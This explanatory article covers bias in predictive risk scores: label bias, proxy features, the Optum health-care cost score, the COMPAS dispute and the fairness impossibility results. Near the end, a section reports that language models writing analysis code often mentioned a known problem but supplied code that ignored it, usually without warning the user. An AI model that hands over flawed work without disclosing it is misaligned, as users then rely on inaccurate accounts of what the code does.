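# Bias in predictive decision systems and why it is hard to correct

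## How predictive scores are built and where bias enters

A predictive decision system is software that assigns a number to a person, usually an estimate of risk, to help an institution decide how to treat that person. Courts consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and hospitals use them to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lenders, employers, schools and welfare offices use similar systems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges can consult a risk score before trial.

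Institutions want these scores largely to replace written rules and officials' judgement. A written rule might grant a household aid if its income is below some line and it has enough members. Such rules are easy to apply but crude, and agencies rarely test whether they work. An official's judgement takes staff time, varies from one official to the next and may be prejudiced. A model quickly applies one formula to everyone and predicts a concrete outcome, which looks more neutral than a person's opinion. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight widely used systems and found that developers made the same claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The online lender Upstart, for instance, advertised that 73% of its loans were fully automated.

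Some evidence supports scoring, though Wang and colleagues reject the claims made for it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan report that statistical models have beaten human experts in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks. They cite a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate. They caution that a model is only as reliable as the records it is based on.

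### From past records to a decision

To predict reoffending, a county might start with the files of every defendant its judges released over several years. From each file, the developer takes inputs, called features, such as age and number of earlier arrests, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. For a court, the label is often whether police arrested the person again within a set period.

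A fitting procedure then searches for the weights on the inputs that bring the model's output as close as possible to the labels across all the past cases. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. In their data the relation between those two inputs and a later arrest was roughly:

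risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1 − age/100 + (earlier arrests)/2

A 30-year-old with no earlier arrests has z = −1.3 and a risk of 21%, which is the person's score. With two earlier arrests, z rises to −0.3 and the score to 43%.

Someone must still choose a threshold, the score above which the institution flags a person or treats them differently. The textbook's chapter *Classification* explains that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that wrongly flagging someone does harm *a* and missing someone does harm *b*. Flagging a person whose risk is *r* then has an expected harm of (1 − *r*)*a*, and leaving that person alone has an expected harm of *rb*, so flagging is better when *r* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. A court that considers a needless detention four times as bad as a missed offence should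 set it at 0.8, well above either 30-year-old's score. In practice, capacity often determines the threshold, as when a programme with 200 places takes the people with the 200 highest scores. In many systems, a judge or caseworker sees the score and makes the final decision.

### Counting the errors

In a simple example, a model gives each of 1,000 people a high or low score, and an office flags everyone with a high score. The office later checks who had the outcome.

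| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score (flagged) | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Low score (not flagged) | 80 | 680 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome (here 200 of 1,000, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the office flagged (120 of 800, or 15%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the office did not flag (80 of 200, or 40%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (120 of 240, or 50%). The 120 people flagged by mistake are 15% of those without the outcome but half of those flagged, so people who quote different measures can easily misunderstand each other.

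A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. In the table, 50% of people with a high score and about 11% of people with a low score have the outcome, so calibration requires both percentages to hold for women, men, and every other group.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. In the table, the person with the outcome scores higher in 51% of such pairs and ties in 43%, so the AUC is 0.725. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

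A sepsis model from Epic, a large hospital software supplier, shows why several measures are useful. The company advertised an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, as Liu and colleagues report, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Which error matters most depends on how the score is used. In *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani advise focusing on false positives when a flag leads to punishment and on false negatives when it leads to help. When base rates differ between groups, an institution generally can't have both a calibrated score and equal error rates. This conflict is at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use.

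All of these measures compare the model with the recorded outcome. If the record is wrong, so are they.

### Records of the wrong people

Bias enters most simply when the past cases used to build a model don't resemble the people it will score. Minority groups supply fewer examples, sometimes fewer than their share of the population, and a model fitted mostly to one group may do badly on another. The overall error rate can hide this. If a model errs on 2% of 900 majority cases and 32% of 100 minority cases, its overall error rate is only 5%.

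A large training dataset does not by itself prevent bias. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, was built from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. But Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. In those places, risk thresholds that made sense for the average jurisdiction lead courts to detain too many people.

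More representative data can often repair this kind of fault. Rodolfa and colleagues give the example of a restaurant hygiene model whose only records come from inspections that followed complaints. A round of random inspections would give it a better sample.

### Records of the wrong thing

Better sampling does little to fix errors in the label itself. Most institutions care about something that nobody records directly, such as crime, illness or job performance, so they train the model on a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. For example, they use arrests as a proxy for crime and managers' reviews as a proxy for job performance. Label bias arises when the error in a proxy label differs systematically between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a medical example in which patients who receive worse care also receive fewer diagnoses, so their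 records make them look healthier than they are.

For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each include 200 who committed an offence. If police detect half of the offences in the first group and a quarter in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily, the records will show 100 offenders in the first group and 50 in the second.

A model that fits these records perfectly predicts an average risk of 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, although the true figure is 20% in both. If the model could tell the groups apart but had no other useful input, a threshold of 8% would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The score would still pass a developer's calibration test against the records, because the average prediction for each group matches its recorded rate.

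The records don't include the detection rates needed to correct the counts, which would bring both groups back to 200 if each count were divided by its rate. Counts of 100 and 50 would also result if police detected half of all offences in both groups and the second group offended half as often. Nothing in the records distinguishes these two cases, and a correction that is right in one would introduce bias in the other.

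Outside evidence can sometimes show how enforcement records differ from actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study by Beckett and colleagues, who used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. They found that the concentration of police in certain areas had led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people doing the same thing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also cite work by Cai and colleagues, who used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding and found that ticketing still varied by neighbourhood. Most offences have no such independent measure. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, published in August 2026, makes the same objection to risk scores in American courts, arguing that a defendant's predicted chance of a new arrest can be higher or lower than their real chance of committing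 a violent crime.

### Five ways a proxy label goes wrong

The detection example illustrates one of several problems with labels. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) distinguish five such problems in *Ground(less) Truth*, using *Y\** for the outcome decision-makers care about and *Y* for the proxy in the data.

**Outcome measurement error** is a systematic gap between *Y\** and *Y*. The harm it does depends on its pattern. Purely random noise does the least harm because a model can still recover the right averages. If police missed half of all offences in both groups, the records would show 100 offences for each, which is too low by the same amount. Error that varies with a person's group produces a false difference, as in the example with 100 and 50.

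The other four problems arise when the decision itself affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it.

**Selective labels** are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A firm has performance reviews only for the people it hired, and a court can't observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released.

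**Selection bias** leaves less outcome data about groups that past decision-makers more often denied opportunities. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges had historically denied bail. When a model's own decisions shape its later training data, they create a feedback loop, which is a particular concern in predictive policing.

**Intervention effects** occur when past decisions changed the outcome. An early hospital model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was in fact lower in the data, probably because hospitals had given them more care. Anyone who used the score to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk down. A model that ignores such effects underestimates the risk of the people who respond best to help.

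**Confounding** occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the past decision and the outcome. For example, a social worker may open an investigation because of something worrying they heard on the telephone, and the same fact may affect what happens to the child, but the model has only the administrative file. Statistical methods can adjust for past decisions when the data contain the reasons for them. Guerdan and colleagues warn that when those reasons are missing, the usual methods can't fully remove the distortion.

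These problems also combine. A court's data may record arrests instead of crimes, and only for defendants who were released. Judges may have based those releases partly on reasons that no one wrote down.

### Proxy labels and proxy features

Proxy features and proxy labels are different, though writers often call both "proxies". A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment) when the attribute itself is not an input. A postcode may be a proxy feature for race. Arrest is a proxy label for crime when it is what the model predicts. Arrests can play both parts when a model uses past arrests to predict future ones.

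Deleting race or sex from the data often achieves little because other features act as proxies for them. The *Classification* chapter describes how many weak clues add up. Visiting the website Pinterest was once slightly more common among American women than men, so a visit is only weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains hundreds of such clues. Suppose that features are independent and normally distributed, and that each differs in mean between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. One feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred together do so 84% of the time, and four hundred 98%. A model with that many inputs can reconstruct the missing attribute if doing so improves its fit to the labels.

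Deleting the proxy features as well isn't always sensible. The age at which someone began programming, for example, correlates with gender but also reflects years of experience, which an employer may legitimately want to know.

Proxy features and proxy labels need different fixes. If a proxy feature is removed, the model still predicts the same flawed label. Replacing the label changes what the model predicts, and the model may then make harmless use of an input that had looked suspicious. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the two kinds of proxy can also interact in a way that undermines the common advice to give a model all the available data.

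Two people can have the same arrest record even though one comes from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one. The first has probably offended less, because an offence is more likely to lead to arrest where policing is heavy. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, adding it to the inputs makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

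In general, if a feature goes up with the proxy label and down with the true outcome (or the reverse) among people who are alike on all the other inputs, leaving it out will not worsen predictions of the true outcome and will usually improve them. The proof assumes that the model's estimate is linear in that feature. The condition is hard to apply because a developer can compute how neighbourhood relates to arrest but must assume how it relates to unrecorded crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending for their county, under a range of assumptions, because nobody had observed it.

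### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, records they set aside before fitting. This is a good check for whether the model has memorised its examples, but it can't reveal a bad label, because the held-out records come from the same source and have the same fault.

Guerdan and colleagues explain this by splitting model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses a recorded quantity to serve as a proxy for *Y\**, and in the prediction step, the developer fits a model to that proxy. Held-out data test only the prediction step, and often nobody notices that the measurement step involved a choice. Researchers overlook it too. Of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, 66 treated the proxy and *Y\** as the same thing.

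Guerdan and colleagues take a useful exercise, the "Oracle Test", from a study of child-welfare screening by Chouldechova and colleagues. The exercise is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy label with perfect accuracy and consider which worries remain. In the two-group example they all do, because a model that predicts the records perfectly still assigns the first group twice the risk.

Developers can partly check the measurement step. They can train on one proxy and test against others, such as failure to appear in court, which a court can record directly. Random sampling can fill in selective labels. The US tax authority, for example, has audited a random sample of taxpayers, so it has outcomes for people it would not otherwise have audited. Liu and colleagues note that such samples are rare where resources are short. Inspecting restaurants at random is also much easier than releasing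 defendants at random.

Where no better data exist, an analyst can vary the assumed detection rates and check whether the conclusion holds. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this with two criminal-justice datasets in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They found that even small biases in the arrest labels were enough to call findings about a tool's fairness into question. This applies to findings that a tool is unfair as well as findings that it is fair, since both rely on the same labels.

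Bias is hard to correct when it persists after the people responsible know about it, or when it returns in another form after they try to fix it. In the two-group example, the police force may accept that it misses more offences in the second group but have no count of them, so it keeps training its model on the recorded figures of 100 and 50. If it removes group membership from the inputs, the model may still infer it from addresses and arrest histories. If it adjusts the scores until both groups have the same average, the model will still rank people within each group partly by how likely the police are to catch them.

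## A health-care score that used cost as a measure of illness

Nobody has a count of the missed offences in the police example, but hospitals do keep records of illness. In 2019, researchers used such records to show that a score meant to find patients who needed extra care was predicting their medical bills instead.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published the study in *Science* as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They did not name the product, but press reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Health systems used the score to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates,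 tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the hospital in the study, every patient received a score during the programme's enrolment period. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It sent the details of patients above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors and asked the doctors to consider the programme for them.

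### Why the developer chose cost

Ideally, a care programme would enrol the patients it can help most. Finding them is difficult because it means estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so a developer only has to predict need.

No database records future need, but insurance claims record what each patient cost, and sicker people cost more on average. The programme also aimed to save money, and patients with large future bills seemed to offer the largest savings. Most of the industry took the same approach. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

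Optum's model used a year of claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer left race out of the inputs.

### Equal cost, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of all primary-care patients whom the hospital treated under certain insurance contracts between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They linked each score to the patient's later spending and to the hospital's medical records, which held diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They could then check the same score against both spending and health.

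The score predicted costs well. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested calibration by race would have found almost nothing wrong, only slightly higher costs for Black patients than for white patients with similar scores.

The result was very different when the researchers compared scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using published studies of mortality, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar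 control alone corresponded to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. The score is calibrated for cost in both groups, but Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score.

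The spending gap had several likely causes. Insurance doesn't pay for time off work, child care or travel to a distant clinic, which are harder for poorer patients to manage. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to research on how doctors perceive them. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The kind of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests later treatment of more advanced disease.

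Counting who got into the programme would not have revealed this bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the group above the automatic threshold, so they looked over-represented. But they were also much sicker than white patients, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what share of the selected patients would have been Black without the bias. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a forecast of a better model's results, because the simulation used patients' recorded conditions, which a working model has to predict.

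### Replacing the label

The researchers then trained three models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers fitted each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

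| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and how much accuracy was lost depends on what the programme is for. The model trained on chronic conditions captured about a quarter less of total spending than the model trained on cost. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care. The chronic-conditions model captured almost as much of the avoidable costs as the cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable costs captured more than either. Total cost was therefore a poor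 choice of label even for a hospital that cared only about the savings the programme could deliver.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer. The company repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

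This is the strongest evidence in the field that changing a label can reduce bias, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The hospital already held a better measure of need than cost. The researchers could see the model's inputs, outputs and label, whereas outsiders studying a commercial score usually have to infer how it works. The company, which alone could change the product, was willing to check the finding and experiment. A court that uses re-arrest as its label, or an employer that uses past hiring decisions, rarely has a second measure clearly closer to what it wants to know.

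The new label is also a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If the hospital's Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition, and a model trained on the count would still underestimate their needs.

### After the study

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company was less receptive in public than it had been when working with the researchers. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, it welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well,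 but the regulators were asking about illness. The company added that the score was one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

Of the patients in the study who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things other than doctors' choices, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home, but the doctors' involvement corrected very little of the bias.

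There is little public evidence of what developers did next. In 2019 the researchers and the company planned to put better health measures into a future version of the product. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) reported that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not say how many of the algorithms were still in use or whether Optum's product was one of them, so it is unclear how much of the 84% reduction reached patients.

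No regulator was making developers change. Ron Wyden, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said in his opening statement at the February 2024 hearing that the federal health department did not "really oversee" the use of such systems, according to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). Obermeyer wanted public insurance programmes such as Medicare to use their buying power instead, paying for an algorithm only if its developer stated exactly what it predicted and its predictions proved accurate in independent data, both overall and for protected groups. A buyer could check the accuracy without seeing inside the model. Obermeyer disclosed that he has a stake in the idea because he co-founded a company that runs such evaluations, though it offers them free to developers.

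### When more data makes a score worse

A health system that has to use cost as its label can still choose the model's inputs. Giving the model all the available data, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call the "kitchen sink" approach, can make the score worse, as adding the neighbourhood did in the arrest example.

Their general result gives the exact size of the effect. Compare a small model with a larger one that has extra inputs, both trained on the proxy label with plenty of data. Moving to the larger model changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

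V − 2C

where V is the variance of the larger model's predictions among people who are alike on the small model's inputs, and C is the covariance of those predictions with the true outcome among the same people. V measures how far the extra inputs move the predictions, and C measures how far the true outcome moves with them. If the label is the true outcome, C equals V, the change is −V, and extra inputs can only help. With a biased label, C may be smaller than half of V, and then the larger model is worse.

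Suppose a group of patients have identical diagnoses, but half of them had high medical bills last year. Adding past spending to the inputs raises predicted need by one unit for the high spenders and lowers it by one unit for the others, so V is 1. If the high spenders' true need is only 0.3 units above the group's average and the others' is 0.3 below, C is 0.3 and the squared error rises by 0.4. The model is right to predict greater need for the high spenders, who are slightly sicker, but it gives past spending too much weight because past spending matters far more for predicting future bills than future illness.

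Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which the 2019 team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. The larger had 150 inputs, covering patients' current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller had only the 128 inputs about current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

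The smaller model identified more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it also selected more Black patients. Because its only inputs were measures of health, it could predict high costs only for people who were ill, and it could not learn which equally ill people tended to use less care. The comparison removed all 22 other inputs at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse. The larger model also used race as an input, which Optum's did not.

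Leaving out inputs is a weaker remedy than changing the label, and the developer still has to decide which ones to drop. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people, which may be too few to train a model on but enough to show which set of inputs works better.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

The 2019 team found the problem because they suspected that cost was a poor measure of illness and had the data to check. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that developers could run before using a model. The term "discriminant validity" comes from psychology, where a depression questionnaire has it if the answers track depression better than something related, such as anxiety.

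To test a predictive model, the analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the true outcome and an "impermissible" outcome that the model should not be predicting. The analyst recalibrates the model's score separately for each outcome, measures the prediction error for every person, and compares the errors across outcomes. The analyst assumes at first that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones, and the model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A failure is inconclusive because there may have been too little data.

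Coston tried the test on a model that used law-school applicants' admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the impermissible outcome was gender but failed when it was race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students. A second version, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed.

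The race result is easy to misread because 93% of the students in the data were white. After recalibration, a score with no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white. Its log loss, a standard error measure that penalises confident mistakes most, would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits students evenly, as above-median grades do. On this measure, race would therefore look well predicted whatever the model had learned. AUC doesn't have this problem, and it supports Coston's concern about the first version. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained on. The data set was also missing some records, particularly for non-white applicants.

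COMPAS, the court score, also failed when Coston tested whether it predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. It narrowly missed the cut-off for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025. Coston points out that a pass would not have shown whether re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

An analyst could apply this approach to a care-management score by naming high cost as the impermissible outcome and having several chronic illnesses as the acceptable one. But the analyst would first have to suspect that cost was the problem, and would need medical records like those the 2019 study relied on.

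### Leaving the choice of target to a language model

Analysts now often ask language models to write their predictive models, and the language model can end up choosing the target too. In a randomised study by the AI company Anthropic, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston cite that figure in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) as a reason to check whether language models choose targets well.

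Zhang and Coston tested how 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handled the intervention effects described earlier, in which past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. For example, a hospital that wants to know who needs a care programme should predict how patients would fare without it, but some patients in its records were already enrolled. They counted a response as correct if its code dealt with this problem, for example by training only on people who had not enrolled. They collected 9,240 responses to tasks in child welfare, job training and health care, using the same synthetic hospital data for the health-care tasks. Another language model graded most of the responses, and its grades on this measure closely matched a human author's on the samples they checked.

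Given only a general description of the task, the six models tested in August 2026 got none of the health-care or child-welfare responses right. Five newer models tested in September were right in 2% of responses for health care, 23% for child welfare and 78% for job training. The job-training data are well known in research on cause and effect, so the models may have learned the right method from published work.

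When the request included a little context, explaining in ordinary language how the programme affected outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models were right at least 99% of the time in all three settings, while the older ones were right only 51% to 57% of the time. The newer models seem able to solve the problem but often don't unless the user brings it up. In 40% of their health-care responses to the request without this context, they mentioned that enrolment could affect outcomes but then supplied code that did not account for this effect. Fewer than half of those responses warned the user that the code did not estimate the outcome without the programme.

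Zhang and Coston set cost as the outcome in their health-care task, while noting that it is an imperfect measure of need. Code they graded as correct would therefore still rank patients by expected spending. They did not test whether a language model would flag a bad label. Only about 0.9% of the records came from enrolled patients, so the correction they were looking for removes or adjusts a small part of the data, whereas the cost label affects every patient.

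## COMPAS and the dispute over what a fair risk score is

Courts have nothing like the medical records that exposed the fault in Optum's score, so people who test a court's score usually have to compare it with later arrests. The best-known dispute about bias in predictive systems is over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts such arrests. Both sides used the same scores and arrest records but disagreed about whether the score was biased.

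### The score and its use in court

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998 to help plan offenders' rehabilitation, and courts later adopted it for decisions about bail and sentencing. The software uses 137 items from defendants' questionnaire answers and criminal records to produce separate scores, from 1 to 10, for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, though it told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that the inputs include education and whether the defendant has a job.

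*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), reported that judges in nine states received risk scores when sentencing. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores came with warnings about the tool's limitations. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

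### What ProPublica found

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found that about 4% of the matches were wrong.

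Following Northpointe's own guide, they counted a person as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Minor offences such as driving with an expired licence counted, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not. The error rates come from 7,214 people with enough follow-up, and the reporters treated a medium or high score as a flag. The figures for Black and white defendants were:

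| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrest rate among people with low scores | 35% | 29% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. Counting only high scores as flags lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms.

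ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age group and sex who had similar criminal records and charges and the same outcome over the next two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to have a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison left out many of COMPAS's inputs. Answers about work or schooling could produce the remaining gap whether or not they predict rearrest well.

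### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge reading a score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will be rearrested, so the company looked at how often people with a given score were rearrested. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of one group and 59% of the other with medium or high scores were rearrested, so such a score meant much the same for both. Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended COMPAS and found that its scores were calibrated.

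Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' figures on the same data. She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its positive predictive values were similar for Black and white defendants at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but that the two groups' error rates differed across the whole range of cut-offs.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no flag. Consider a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for positive predictive value. Of the *pN* people with the outcome, the institution flags a share 1 − FNR, so the number of correct flags is

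(1 − FNR) × *pN*

The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not have the outcome, so the number of false flags is

FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio therefore gives the number of false flags, and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

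If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, and the false positive rates can't be equal. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, and that the base rates are those of Broward County. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of those rearrested) | 332 | 254 |
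| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 221 | 169 |
| Not rearrested | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The group with more rearrests has more correct flags. If both groups have the same PPV, that group must also have more false flags, and these are spread across fewer people who were not rearrested.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a companion theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It covers the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold, and involves three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, and the two groups must have the same average score among people with the outcome and, separately, among people without it.

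To see why these conflict, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Per person, this gives

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*

which rearranges to *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

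All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's result also has an exception for equal base rates, but its other exception is slightly wider than perfect prediction. If everyone flagged as high risk reoffends, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the flag misses other people who reoffend. No court score comes close to either standard of accuracy. The same conflict arises in PATTERN, a risk score for people in US federal prisons.

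### What the theorems leave open

The size of the gap depends partly on how well the score predicts, so neither theorem shows that a gap as large as Broward County's was unavoidable. With the same base rates but a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates for the two groups would be 10% and 6%. Most of the 17-point gap in the worked example comes from combining unequal base rates with a mediocre predictor.

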